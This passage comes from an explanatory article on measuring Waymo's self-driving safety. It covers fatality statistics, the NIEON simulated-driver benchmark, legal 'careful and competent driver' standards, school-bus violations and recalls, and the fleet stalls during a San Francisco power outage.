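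Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles, just short of the first threshold, but it does not meet the condition of no deaths. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The calculation counts this death even though the Waymo was standing still. The required distance rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 580 million with two. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths reliably, and it does not report them separately.

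The distance needed also depends on which human rate is used. On the ordinary city roads that Teoh and colleagues studied, human-driven vehicles were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Using that rate would reduce the distance needed to about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the roughly 50 million miles of that study, but a fleet that matched human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result.

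Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* estimated that Waymo, then giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average driver. The fleet has grown much faster than that estimate assumed. But more miles cannot fully answer the objection that the data describe past software. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because separating them would leave too few crashes per version to analyze. A dangerous fault in a new version could therefore have little effect on the total until that version had driven many miles.

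### A simulated attentive driver

To judge software before release, Waymo uses a simulated human called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". This is a sober driver who is already looking at the danger when it appears. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains how the company compares the two in situations where another road user creates the danger. The main difficulty is deciding when the simulated driver should react. People respond quickly to a child who runs into the road and more slowly to a car that drifts gradually out of its lane. The model therefore uses

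$$t_{\text{response}} = a + b\,t_{\text{ramp}},$$

where $t_{\text{ramp}}$ is the time between the first sign of danger and the point where it is unmistakable. Researchers fitted the formula to real drivers who had their eyes on the road. If $a$ were 0.5 seconds and $b$ were 0.5, the driver would respond after 0.7 seconds to a danger that took 0.4 seconds to become clear, and after 1.5 seconds to one that took two. Lowering $a$ makes the simulated driver faster and the test stricter, much like choosing a better driver from the human population.

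Waymo then counts each driver's collisions in simulation, and how many of them cause injuries. In 2022 it published results for reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. NIEON is a harder standard than the average driver, but the sample was so small that the two results differ by only a handful of crashes. Waymo also built the software, the simulator and the human model.

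In January 2026 the company applied a model of this kind to a real crash. A child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car hit the child, who had minor injuries. According to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026), the car had braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph. Using its model, Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, because energy grows with the square of speed.

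The NIEON comparison starts both drivers at the same speed and in the same position, so it tests only how they react. It can show that a car braked well in an emergency, but not whether a better driver would have avoided the emergency. For example, a careful driver who saw children and double-parked cars near a school might already have slowed down.

### The careful and competent driver in law

British law sets a standard that includes this kind of foresight. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles that aim for a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make roads safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles. Cars that drove slightly worse than careful drivers but replaced many dangerous drivers could meet the second aim and fail the first. The main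 authorisation scheme still needs detailed regulations, and as of 2025 the government planned to bring it into force in the second half of 2027.

The phrase resembles the test for the existing offence of dangerous driving, which compares a driver with a "competent and careful" one. Courts apply that test to one event at a time, after hearing witnesses and argument. A regulator who must approve software for millions of journeys needs a more precise test.

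UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, requires the system to avoid any collision that a competent and careful human driver could avoid, and its guidance describes such a driver in numbers. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g within 0.6 seconds. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres before braking starts. The model gives every manufacturer the same clear test, but its fixed delay is cruder than NIEON's varying one, and it does not assess whether the driver should have left more room.

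### School buses and faults without crashes

A car can also break an important rule many times without adding to the crash count. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a bus stopped this way, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, then documented 19 cases since the start of the school year. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when it drove past the bus. Waymo identified a software fault and announced a recall that December, which meant a software update. The company pointed out that nobody had been hurt, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

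A fault like this can recur in every car that runs the same software. It also barely affects a rate per mile, because only a tiny fraction of miles involve a stopped school bus. The right measure is the number of violations per stopped bus that the cars meet. By the same reasoning as for deaths, showing that cars wrongly pass fewer than one bus in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a violation.

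Waymo's chief safety officer told KSAT, in *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), that updates finished by 17 November had brought performance around school buses to "a level better than human drivers", but his statement gave no rate for either Waymo's cars or human drivers. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because schools were closed for part of that period and a car can illegally pass a school bus without getting a citation.

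### When many cars stop at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic signals across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at dark intersections, some in the way of other traffic, and the company suspended its service.

The cars had a rule to treat intersections with dark signals as four-way stops. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, though, a car first sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The outage led to so many requests at once that replies were slow, and cars stayed stopped while they waited.

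Suppose a remote team can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receives five. During an outage it receives 30, so the queue grows by ten a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait ten minutes for an answer. A test with one car at one dark traffic light would not have revealed this delay, because the team would have answered within seconds.

For a single car, stopping to ask is a reasonable fallback because it causes only a short delay and makes a serious collision less likely. But when one cause stops many cars together, they can block intersections and delay ambulances and fire engines when the city needs them most, so stopping is not a safe policy for the fleet. A better fallback would let a car that gets no answer within a set time cross cautiously or pull over. Waymo chose to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross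 dark signals with less hesitation.

The crash statistics would capture little of this harm. Waymo counts a collision if another vehicle hits its stationary car, but its comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. The comparison also does not measure delays to other traffic. An evaluator would need to record how many cars stopped, where and for how long, and whether they blocked an emergency vehicle.

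Besides stopping too readily, the fleet could also fail to stop when it should. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of a 40 mph road in Texas. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the software could detect the water and slow down, but might not stop on faster roads. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. A full stop would have been the right fallback here, so a general instruction to stop more often or less often would have fixed one fault and made the other worse.

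Waymo's cars have also had trouble where people close lanes or direct traffic. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after at least 13 incidents in which its cars drove onto closed sections of freeway, and it kept them off freeways while it worked on a fix. In November, California barred the cars from its freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes. It issued another recall at the same time because a car following a police officer's signals had a collision after something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Police often direct traffic when signals fail, so that fault could also matter in a power cut.

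Keeping cars off a type of road is also a fallback, and it leaves no vehicles stranded in traffic. But it makes the service less useful and works only for dangers that the operator can map in advance. Freeways, for example, are easy to mark off, but nobody knows beforehand which intersections will lose power.
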